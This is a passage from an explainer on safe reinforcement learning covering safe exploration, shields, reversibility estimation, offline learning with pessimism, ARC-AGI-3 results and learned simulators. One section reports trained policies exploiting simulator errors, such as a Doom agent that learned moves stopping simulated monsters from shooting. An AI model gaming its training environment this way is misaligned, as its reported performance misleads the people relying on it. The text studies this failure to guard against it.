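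Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently, so the agent may reject some safe policies. They simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps and measured how much it reduced its uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain.

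| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, the less cautious rovers learned more, but an operator with only one rover might not accept a 30% chance of losing it. These probabilities also depend on the agent's beliefs. If it assigns almost no probability to a kind of terrain that traps it, a safety level of 98% offers little protection against that terrain.

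### Planning for the worst plausible model

ActSafe extends safe-set methods to an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead. The agent learns a model of the environment and tracks how uncertain that model is. It considers only policies that it estimates would stay within the safety limit under the worst model that is still plausible. At first, it chooses the ones it will learn most from about the environment, and as its uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, it turns to earning reward.

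A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees that, with high probability, the policy used in each training episode, as well as the final policy, keeps its expected cost within the limit. Because the limit applies to an average over an episode's possible outcomes, the theorem still permits occasional catastrophes. The bound on the number of exploration episodes also grows at least as fast as the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

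In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version of ActSafe that planned with its average model broke the limits in both tasks, and so did an exploration method with no safety requirement. On the pendulum task, ActSafe then earned less reward than the others, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

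As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on simulated robots that navigate by camera, using an ensemble of neural networks as the model. When the networks' predictions differ, the agent treats the outcome as uncertain. ActSafe violated the limits much less than the competing methods and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm. But every method first had 200,000 steps of practice without penalties for unsafe behaviour. They consider it impractical to make an agent safe when its networks start with random weights and it has no prior knowledge.

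The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, a small share for a simulator, but a company would still need a place where its agent could make 200,000 unrestricted moves. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics, at least one policy that is already safe, and a model whose uncertainty ranges contain the truth. If all the networks in the ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the agent goes ahead with a dangerous action.

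### Blocking dangerous actions with a shield

A *shield* is a separate program that stops the agent from taking actions that could lead to a known hazard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two arrangements. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check each action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, an engineer needs a model of the hazards, though not of everything in the environment. A computer first marks the hazardous states. It then marks every state in which all actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The agent may take only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) similarly defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe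 states whatever the environment does.

For example, suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres, because another 6 could enter before the valve closes. The agent therefore doesn't have to cause an overflow to learn to avoid one. But if the valve is worn and lets in 3 litres a second, the shield will still allow the agent to open it at 94 litres, and the tank may overflow.

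A shield that allows no risk would never let the agent rebuild a database without a backup, even if the chance of loss were only 0.1%. A probabilistic shield blocks only actions whose risk is above a threshold. The small risks it permits still add up over many actions.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the hazard model automatically from a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, and in another it had to avoid a pursuer. The experiments compared an unshielded standard algorithm with a version restricted to permitted actions, at several thresholds and over five runs each. According to the paper, the shield let the agent concentrate on its goal in the pursuit task instead of learning by trial and error how to escape. But the shield and the test environment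 came from the same program, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the hazard model is wrong.

Engineers can add a related device, the *safety filter*, to almost any learning algorithm. But As and colleagues warn that the agent may then explore arbitrarily badly, because the filter changes the agent's actions without regard to what it needs to learn. A filter can therefore keep an agent safe but prevent it from ever finding a good policy.

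### Learning to undo

When nobody can supply a model of the hazards, an agent can try to learn which situations it knows how to leave. This is one approach to *reset-free* learning, in which the agent returns itself to the start after each attempt so that a person doesn't have to. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) simultaneously train a forward policy that tries to do the task and a reset policy that tries to undo it.

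The reset policy also checks the forward policy's actions. The reset policy learns a value for each action, and if success at resetting earns 1 and failure 0, this value estimates the chance of resetting successfully after that action. When the forward policy proposes an action whose reset value is below a threshold, the agent starts resetting instead of taking it. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the agent explores further. If the agent fails to reset after a set number of attempts, a person has to step in with a *hard reset*.

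Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks against standard training, which used a hard reset after every episode. In the first, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. Their method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. In the second, a robot called the cheetah had to run along a 14-metre cliff without falling off. Their method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as standard training and earned substantially more reward, because the agent spent less time in states it could not leave.

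With one reset attempt before calling for help, the puck-pushing agent used 64% fewer hard resets than standard training. With four attempts, it used about 86% fewer but lost up to a quarter of its reward. In a small grid world, a higher threshold for approving actions cut hard resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve.

These results concern how much human help an agent needs, and are much less encouraging for permanent mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. On a database without a backup, the agent would learn to avoid deleting the data only after the data was permanently lost. Their method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

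### Guessing what cannot be undone

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility without practising resets. A program looks at pairs of events from past experience and learns to predict which came first. If a whole glass always comes before a broken one, an irreversible action probably separates them. If an open door sometimes comes before a closed one and sometimes after, the change is probably reversible. The recorded order supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the pairs.

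The agent can use these estimates to avoid or reject actions that seem irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only events within a fixed window of time, so that it can miss a return that takes longer. It also criticises the use of a single threshold for every situation, which has to be retuned for each environment. The paper proposes keeping a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps, and combining it with a rollback to an earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* trains its classifier directly on labels marking whether a state is reversible, so somebody has to provide those labels.

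The order of past events is only indirect evidence about the future. If a log shows many deletions followed by successful restorations, deleting will still look reversible after the backup service has failed. Rare losses are also easy to miss. If each rebuild has a 10% chance of destroying the data, a record of twenty rebuilds has about a 12% chance of showing no losses. If the state includes a clock, every event has a fixed order, and the program may instead classify harmless actions as irreversible.

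Researchers are still working out how to compare such methods. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) introduces a scale of reversibility to measure the "cliff" at which reset-free learning breaks down.

### How much has worked on physical machines?

The rover, ActSafe and *Leave no Trace* experiments all took place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The evidence from physical machines mostly concerns simpler controllers. Turchetta and colleagues report that SafeOpt had already tuned the controller of a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. According to As and colleagues, related methods have learned quickly and safely on other real systems, but they work only for policies with a few adjustable numbers. A typical example is a PID controller, which corrects an error based on its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. As and colleagues also mention demonstrations on real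 hardware of neural networks that learn to predict whether an action is safe. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a large neural network could learn a complicated task on a physical machine without ever breaking a limit.

A physical robot also has to infer from noisy sensors whether a reset has succeeded, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues could check the exact state of their simulation. If the robot mistakes a failed reset for a successful one, it will begin the next attempt from a state it has never learned to leave.

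As and colleagues suggest that the initial safe policies could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. A company that has operated its equipment for years may already have such records, including some of actions it would not want an agent to try.

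## What can an agent learn from records before it acts?

A company that has run its database for years may have a record of every fault, what its operators did about it and the state of the database an hour later. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on such a log, which is a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and next states. The agent runs no new trials, so it cannot damage the live system during training. But the log contains results only for the actions the operators chose, and the agent cannot test the others.

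### Why Q-learning overvalues untested actions

Suppose the operators always patched a degraded database and never used any of five other repair commands. Patching is worth about 88, and each of the other commands is really worth 75. A table would keep its starting values for the five unused commands, but a neural network estimates their values from similar cases in the log. If each estimate is equally likely to be 15 too high or 15 too low, independently of the others, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one of them is 90. The agent would then prefer an untried command to patching.

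An agent that learns by acting could run the command, see the poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from the log cannot. Q-learning also spreads the error to the states that lead to a degraded database. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this *extrapolation error*. Its remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to propose actions like those in the log, and the agent chooses only among these.

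*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several algorithms on fixed logs of Atari games, each produced by a single policy. The existing algorithms generally did worse than the policy that produced the log. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning outperformed them all.

### How well the log covers the best policy

An agent can only improve on its operators if the log contains some examples of better actions. Theorists measure this by dividing how often the best policy takes an action in a state by how often that state and action appear together in the log. The largest of these ratios is the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, C*. An agent that always patches rather than rebuilding will, in the long run, patch on about a sixth of all steps. The ratio for patching is about 17 if the operators usually rebuilt and only 1% of the log's rows are patches,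 and it is infinite if they never patched.

The coefficient in the section on resets covered every policy under consideration. C* concerns only the best one, so it does not matter how well the log covers actions that the best policy never takes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner can get within ε of the best policy from a log of about

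S · C* / ( (1−γ)³ ε² )

records, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is the formula for a model-based learner with a generative model, except that C* replaces the number of actions A. For the earlier problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a log of the best policy at work (C* = 1) would need 10⁹ records. A log in which the best actions are a thousand times rarer would need 10¹². These are worst-case figures, like the earlier ones, but they show how expensive it is to learn from people who rarely did the right thing.

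### Choosing by the lower bound

To get this guarantee, the learner must avoid being misled by actions the log covers poorly. The usual method is *pessimism*, which ranks policies by a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the policy's true value is very unlikely to fall below. The learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate that is larger where there are fewer records. In *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), the penalty is a constant times H · log(HSA/δ) / √n, where n is the number of records of that action in that state at that step, so halving the penalty takes four times as many records.

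Suppose the log of a database without a backup contains 2,500 patches and four rebuilds, and all four rebuilds succeeded. The next table applies a simplified penalty of 50/√n once to each policy.

| Policy | Records | Estimated value | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch | 2,500 | 88 | 1 | 87 |
| Always rebuild | 4 | 99 | 25 | 74 |

A learner that trusted the estimates would rebuild, while the pessimistic learner would patch. If a rebuild has a 10% chance of failing, four in a row will all succeed about two-thirds of the time, so four successes are weak evidence that rebuilding is safe.

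Three lines of algebra explain why only the best policy needs good coverage. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives them for single decisions, but they apply equally to long sequences. Let V be a policy's true value and L its lower bound. The loss from following the chosen policy instead of the best one is

V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − L(best)] + [L(best) − L(chosen)] + [L(chosen) − V(chosen)]

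The middle bracket cannot be positive, because the learner chose the policy with the highest L. The last bracket cannot be positive either, because L is a lower bound. The loss is therefore at most V(best) − L(best), the amount by which the learner undervalued the best policy. In the example, this amount is 1, no matter how wrong the estimate for rebuilding is.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that pessimism is also nearly optimal for a given log, at least in *linear MDPs*, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. No other method can improve on it there by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon.

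Pessimism is the reverse of the optimism in UCRL2 and the exploration bonuses, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A pessimistic agent never tries an action it underrates. If rebuilding were perfectly safe, the company would lose about 11 points of value by patching forever, but it could still collect more evidence and change its mind. If it rebuilds when that is unsafe, it may lose all its data. Where mistakes are permanent, it makes sense to accept the risk of passing up a good action.

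The penalty accounts only for having too few records. Suppose the operators rebuilt only after inspecting the disks, but nobody logged the inspections. After 2,500 successful rebuilds, the penalty is 1 and the lower bound is 98, so the pessimistic agent also rebuilds, but without inspecting the disks. More records of the same kind would shrink the penalty further without making the agent's rebuilds any safer.

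### Judging a new policy from old records

Before handing over the database, the owner wants to know how the new policy will perform. The most direct way to find out from a log is to look at what happened when the operators did what the policy would have done. *Importance sampling* does this, giving more weight to matching records that were less likely to occur. If the operators had a 1 in 50 chance of acting as the policy would, each matching record counts 50 times.

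The number of records that match a plan falls quickly as the plan gets longer. Suppose the operators chose between two actions with equal probability at each step. A given 10-step plan then matches about one record in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so about 980 of a million records are usable. For a 20-step plan, only about one is. If the 10-step plan causes a disaster once in a thousand times, there is a 38% chance that the 980 records contain no disaster.

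More records match the new policy if the operators usually chose the actions it would choose. With a 90% chance of agreement at each step, about 35% of 10-step records match at every step. For 100-step records, the share falls to about one in 38,000.

The alternative is to join steps from different records. If one record shows a working database becoming degraded, and another shows a degraded database being lost, the learner can combine them to estimate the chance of the whole sequence. Joining steps is why the formula with C* does not grow exponentially with the horizon, and it is also the basis for building a simulator from a log. It relies on the Markov property, so the log must include everything about the state that affects what happens next. In the example of the unlogged inspections, joining the steps would give a precise but wrong estimate.

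### The gap in careful operators' logs

Good operators stay away from danger, so their logs contain little about it. The tank from the previous section overflows above 100 litres. If the operators never let the level rise above 80 litres in ten years, their 87,600 hourly readings include none from above 80 litres, where the agent most needs to know what to do.

A pessimistic agent would also try to stay below 80 litres. But if a stuck valve fills the tank to 95 litres, the log does not help the agent bring the level down. The log has no record of opening either the drain or the inlet at that level, so the agent penalises both actions equally, even though opening the drain would solve the problem and opening the inlet would flood the room.

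Records of near misses can fill part of this gap. If the tank once reached 97 litres before a technician opened the drain by hand, that record covers both the dangerous region and a way out of it. But such records are rare, and they include only cases that ended well. A learner trained only on these records would overestimate its chance of recovering, especially if the real disasters also destroyed the logging equipment.

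People write about disasters, but mostly without saying how often the same action went well. Suppose an agent finds five accounts of rebuilds that destroyed a database. If they come from 50 rebuilds, the risk is 10%, and if they come from 50,000, it is 0.01%. Rebuilding is worthwhile if the risk is below about 4%, so the agent can't decide whether to rebuild from the five accounts alone. It can learn from them that a rebuild can destroy the data, and may learn how, which it couldn't learn from the operators' own log if that contained no losses.

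These accounts are also in the wrong form for Q-learning, which needs numbered states and actions. A person can learn from Grigorev's account of losing his database without repeating the mistake, and a language model can too, to some extent.

### Pretraining on other people's mistakes

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The text includes manuals, forum posts and incident reports, so the model learns about the consequences of many actions it never took. It can then generate warnings, such as that deleting a database may also delete its snapshots. It can also generate procedures, such as restoring a backup to a spare machine before relying on the backup.

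An agent cannot learn the current state of a particular system from pretraining. Manuals don't record whether a company's backup ran last night or which of its two servers holds live data. Claude Code could operate Terraform well enough for Grigorev, but it made a mistake about what a file on an old laptop described.

Car repair gives a rough idea of how large this gap can be. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports a test by Partly, which sells an AI model trained on licensed manufacturers' data. Partly's model identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars, while the best general model, given the car's identification number and access to the open web, identified 4 in 20. Partly was testing its own product, so the figures need independent confirmation, but public text plausibly covers cars in general much better than it covers one particular car.

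The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, argued in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models can automate work only where their training covers the subject and something provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It said human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of the subject in this way. If so, an agent could learn little about a system unlike anything in its records. The paper introduced a benchmark that tests this directly.

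### Unfamiliar games in few actions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can take at most seven kinds of action, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept most of the games private so that developers could not train on them. The human baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time.

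The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the level score is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

*VISTA* (2026) gives the official scoring formula, under which an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score zero, and the final score is an average over all the games. In official tests, the agent has to stop once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

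When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for OpenAI's new model, each using a different *harness*. A harness is the program that shows the model each frame, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

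| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

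Much of the improvement came from better memory. In July, OpenAI had tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, just by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Better vision may also account for some of the improvement. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it had scored only 0.40% on the official games at launch.

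The early scores probably understated how well models could work out rules, because poor vision may also have lowered them. ARC Prize argued that perception was not the obstacle, since a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with the same frames. But that harness also let the model run code on past frames, which could make up for poor vision.

Even so, the results are strong evidence against the claim that models can learn only within subjects they already know. The Atari agent described earlier needed 38 days of play for each game, while a person needs only a few moves to a few dozen to finish a level of ARC-AGI-3. Astra wrote short notes on how each game worked and used them to plan, which is model-based learning from very little data. It is less clear how far this ability extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model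 impressive but says the main unknown is its robustness, and he expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Written records help in these games as well. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), one agent wrote manuals for the games and others read them before playing. Gemini 3.7 Flash, using manuals written by GPT-5.6, scored 96.42, slightly above the 95.4 reported for humans. The test covered only the public games, which are easier, and the manuals described the same games the readers then played. A company's agent would have this advantage only if someone had written an equally exact manual for the company's systems.

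Players can also recover from fatal moves in these games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the player can restart the current level at any time, which counts as one action. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that makes a fatal move on its tenth action, restarts and then finishes in 15 has used 26 actions, and still scores 59%. The human players could restart levels too, so the comparison with them is fair, but the score does not show how an agent would play if it could not restart after a fatal move.

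ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one trial is enough to learn what a button does. But rebuilding a database once gives an agent very little evidence about the risk of losing the data, however well it reasons. To estimate that risk, the agent needs many rebuilds of its own or a record of rebuilds done by others.

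## How far can a learned simulator stand in for the world?

A company with a long record of rebuilds can use that record to train a world model, or *learned simulator*, and let the agent practise there. What the agent learns is useful only if the simulator's predictions match the real system, and the predictions that matter most for safety are often based on the least data.

### Learning, practising and checking

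Most systems that use a learned simulator go through the same cycle:

1. The agent, or a person, acts in the real environment and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. A training program fits a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action.
3. The agent uses the model either to practise, by training its policy on imagined experience, or to plan, by comparing the imagined results of several actions before it chooses one.
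4. The agent acts in the real environment again, and the new records show where the model was wrong.
5. The training program refits the model, and the cycle starts over.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepMind's MuZero, which uses its model to plan. The model predicts only what the search needs, which is the reward, the value of the position and the most promising moves, rather than what the next screen will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although its search did not have the rules. On Atari it used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames, or about 38 days.

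The Dreamer agents practise in learned models of their environments. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes.

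In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran a Dreamer agent directly on physical robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, and robot arms learned to pick up and place objects in eight to ten hours. After a fall, the walking robot could try again from where it lay, so the researchers moved it only when it ran out of floor space.

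Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft without acting in the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and tested the finished agent in 1,000 new worlds.

| System | Real interaction while learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 20 billion frames per game (over 10 years) | Best overall scores of its time |
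| Third Dreamer, Minecraft | Up to 100 million steps (58 days) | Every agent found diamonds |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | None, only recordings | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes |
| DayDreamer, four-legged robot | About 1 hour | Walked |

The table shows how much real interaction learners with models have needed, from years to none. The tasks differ too much for a ranking. Even the two Minecraft agents had different controls, since Dreamer 4 had to make its tools with the mouse while the earlier agent had ready-made commands for this.

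### Practising in recorded play

Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. It first trains on the recordings to predict the next video frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to recognise when they have completed a task. Finally, it practises inside its own predictions and adjusts its policy to increase the reward the model predicts, with a penalty for moving too far from what the players did.

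The practice carried over to the real game. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, in 29% of episodes. An agent that started from Google's pretrained model Gemma 3 and imitated the same recordings made one in 11%. Practice in the model also made Dreamer 4 faster than the versions that only imitated. Still, it found diamonds in only about seven of the 1,000 episodes.

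Hafner and colleagues tested the simulator separately by asking a person to play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier Minecraft simulator, the player could complete only five. When the player placed a few blocks, that simulator would add large structures that nobody had built.

This is a better test than asking whether the video looks realistic, but it covers only short tasks. Dreamer 4's simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. A simulator with such a short memory cannot reliably represent permanent loss, because if the player destroys something and looks away for long enough, the simulator may put it back.

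In the experiments, a simulator trained on all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as one trained with all the actions. It also predicted them fairly well in two parts of the game for which it had video but no actions. When it had no video of one of those parts, it predicted them poorly there. A company could therefore make good use of recordings that lack the operators' actions, but it would still need recordings of the situations it wants to simulate.

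### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh around 2000, limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its real value. Suppose the simulator has all the rewards exactly right, and every reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε_P be the largest total absolute difference between the simulated and real next-state probabilities, for any state and action. If a rebuild really succeeds 90% of the time and destroys the data 10% of the time, and the simulator has 92% and 8%, the total difference is 0.04. The error in the policy's value is then at most

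γ · ε_P / ( 2(1−γ)² )

The formula takes two steps to derive. Half of ε_P is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. Two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1−γ), so a single step of wrong prediction changes the value by at most ε_P / (2(1−γ)). The same mistake can recur at every later step, so the total change is at most γ/(1−γ) times that amount.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the simulator's probabilities can change the value by up to about 5 out of a maximum of 100. An error of 0.02 can change it by up to 99, which makes the bound almost useless.

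The lemma's bound is a worst case. In most systems the error is smaller, because many of the simulator's mistakes cancel out or confuse states of similar value. But overlooking a trap brings the error close to the bound. Suppose a working system earns a reward of 1 an hour and has a 0.05% chance each hour of being lost for good, and the simulator leaves out this risk. Then ε_P is 0.001, and the system is worth 100 in the simulator but about 95.3 in reality, an error nearly as large as the lemma allows. If a backup limits each loss to the equivalent of 21 hours of service, the same omission causes an error of only about 1.

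Ruling out such an omission also takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the hourly risk is below 0.05%, a company needs about 6,000 hours of operation without a loss, or more than eight months.

### How a policy exploits its simulator

Training makes these errors worse, because it rewards the policy for any action that the simulator overrates. Suppose a log covers 50 risky commands, with 20 uses of each, and every command has a 10% chance of destroying the data. By luck, about six of the 50 will show no data loss in the log. A simulator that copies the observed frequencies will rate these six as perfectly safe, and the trained policy will use them freely, even though the simulator's average risk across all 50 commands may be exactly right.

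In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom. In one version, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulator, close to the maximum, but only 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random lasted 210. The trained agent had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When they made the simulator's predictions more random, the agent could no longer rely on this, and it survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

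A learned simulator's errors tend to be largest near rare, irreversible events, partly because logs from careful operators contain few of them. Training also usually minimises average error, and if such an event happens once in 10,000 steps, a model that never predicts it is still right about it 99.99% of the time.

Training on recordings selected for success can add to the problem by teaching the simulator that attempts usually succeed. Half of Dreamer 4's training data consisted of sequences in which the player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues used this half to teach the agent what to do, but to avoid that bias they trained the simulator's predictions only on the other half, an unselected sample of play.

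### Keeping the policy where the simulator is reliable

One remedy is to imagine only a few steps at a time. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 15-step sequence has an 86% chance of staying accurate, while a 500-step one has less than 1%. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts many short imagined sequences from states that the agent has really visited. But a short sequence may end before the harm appears. The agent then depends on its estimate of the last state's value, which can also be wrong.

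Another remedy, used by ActSafe, is to train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as a warning. The agent can subtract a penalty from its imagined reward wherever the models disagree, which applies the pessimism described in the previous section to a simulator.

Engineers who write a simulator by hand often use *domain randomization*. They vary quantities they don't know exactly, such as friction or the weight of a robot's parts, and train one policy to work well on average across the variations. This has helped many robots cope with the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss in performance or safety when a policy trained in a simulator runs on the real system. But a policy that works well on average can still be dangerous in some variations.

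As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, combine variation with a penalty. At each step, their program simulates the same action in several variants of the environment and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It adds this to the safety cost:

penalised cost = cost + λ · variance of the predicted next states

The policy must keep the total below the safety limit, so it learns to avoid situations whose outcome depends on details the engineers don't know. The designers choose λ.

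The method relies on a bound related to the simulation lemma. The real safety cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the gap between simulation and reality. This gap is averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can reduce it by staying where the simulator is accurate. Calculating the gap requires data from the real system, so the method uses the disagreement between the variants instead.

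To test SPiDR, a method for safe learning, As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then ran them on the real machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin in reality, while those trained with SPiDR met them in both. SPiDR also performed better on the race car, because the less cautious domain randomization policy often overshot its target. On the four-legged robot, policies trained with RAMU, a competing method, followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

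This is good evidence from real hardware, but the main comparison used only five trials with the car and ten with the robot. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true gap. As with ActSafe, this assumption fails if all the variants leave out the same thing, such as a worn joint. A limit on expected cost also still permits occasional failures.

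### Language models as simulators of software

A web page or a command line consists largely of text, so a language model can predict what it will show after an action. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2024) uses such predictions for planning in a system called WebDreamer. The agent lists several possible clicks or text entries, and a language model describes what the page would look like after each one. The model then judges which action would bring the agent closest to its goal, and the agent performs only that action.

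An agent can try each action on the website itself and go back if it was a bad idea, but it can't go back after confirming a purchase. WebDreamer instead has the agent imagine the result of each action before choosing one. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 17.6% of tasks without planning and 23.6% with WebDreamer. An agent that could try actions and go back completed about 26%. Imagined results provided much of the benefit of real ones, at least on ordinary sites that resemble many others in the model's training text.

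In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe DreamGym, which trains agents in a simulator built from a language model. The model produces the next state and the reward, using step-by-step reasoning and similar past examples. Agents that practised only in this simulator did about as well as agents that practised in the real test environments with standard algorithms. On WebArena, another collection of website copies, agents trained with DreamGym beat those trained with other methods by over 30%. Further training in the real environment improved the agents again and took far fewer real steps than starting from scratch.

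Both projects measured success outside the simulator, which makes their results more convincing than any score from inside it. But most of those tests ran on copies of websites that could be restored, so a wrong prediction led to nothing worse than a failed task.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how actions would change the state of simple text games. When an action changed something important, GPT-4 predicted the result correctly at most 59.9% of the time. If errors were independent, five such predictions in a row would all be right less than 8% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it had no special training for this task. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on enough data from an environment could track its state consistently over long sequences, and could improve agents'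 performance by checking their actions in advance. The gains depended heavily on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered.

Such a simulator also lacks facts about the current state of a company's own systems, which pretraining cannot supply. It can predict that a deletion command will print a confirmation message, but it cannot reliably predict whether the deletion can be undone.

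### Video models for robots

Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, distinguishes video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora, from models that respond to actions. A video of a falling cup is little help to a robot that needs to know what would have happened if it had gripped harder. Models built for physical control include Wayve's GAIA-2, for driving, and NVIDIA's Cosmos. Chatellier judges that these models do very well in constrained settings and specific tasks but do not simulate complex worlds with many agents.

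Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract summary of the next frames instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as moving leaves. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and its developers then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings. With the model planning their movements, robot arms could pick up and place objects in two laboratories from which it had no data. Here, training on general video reduced the robot data needed to a few days' worth, for short tasks that tolerate errors.

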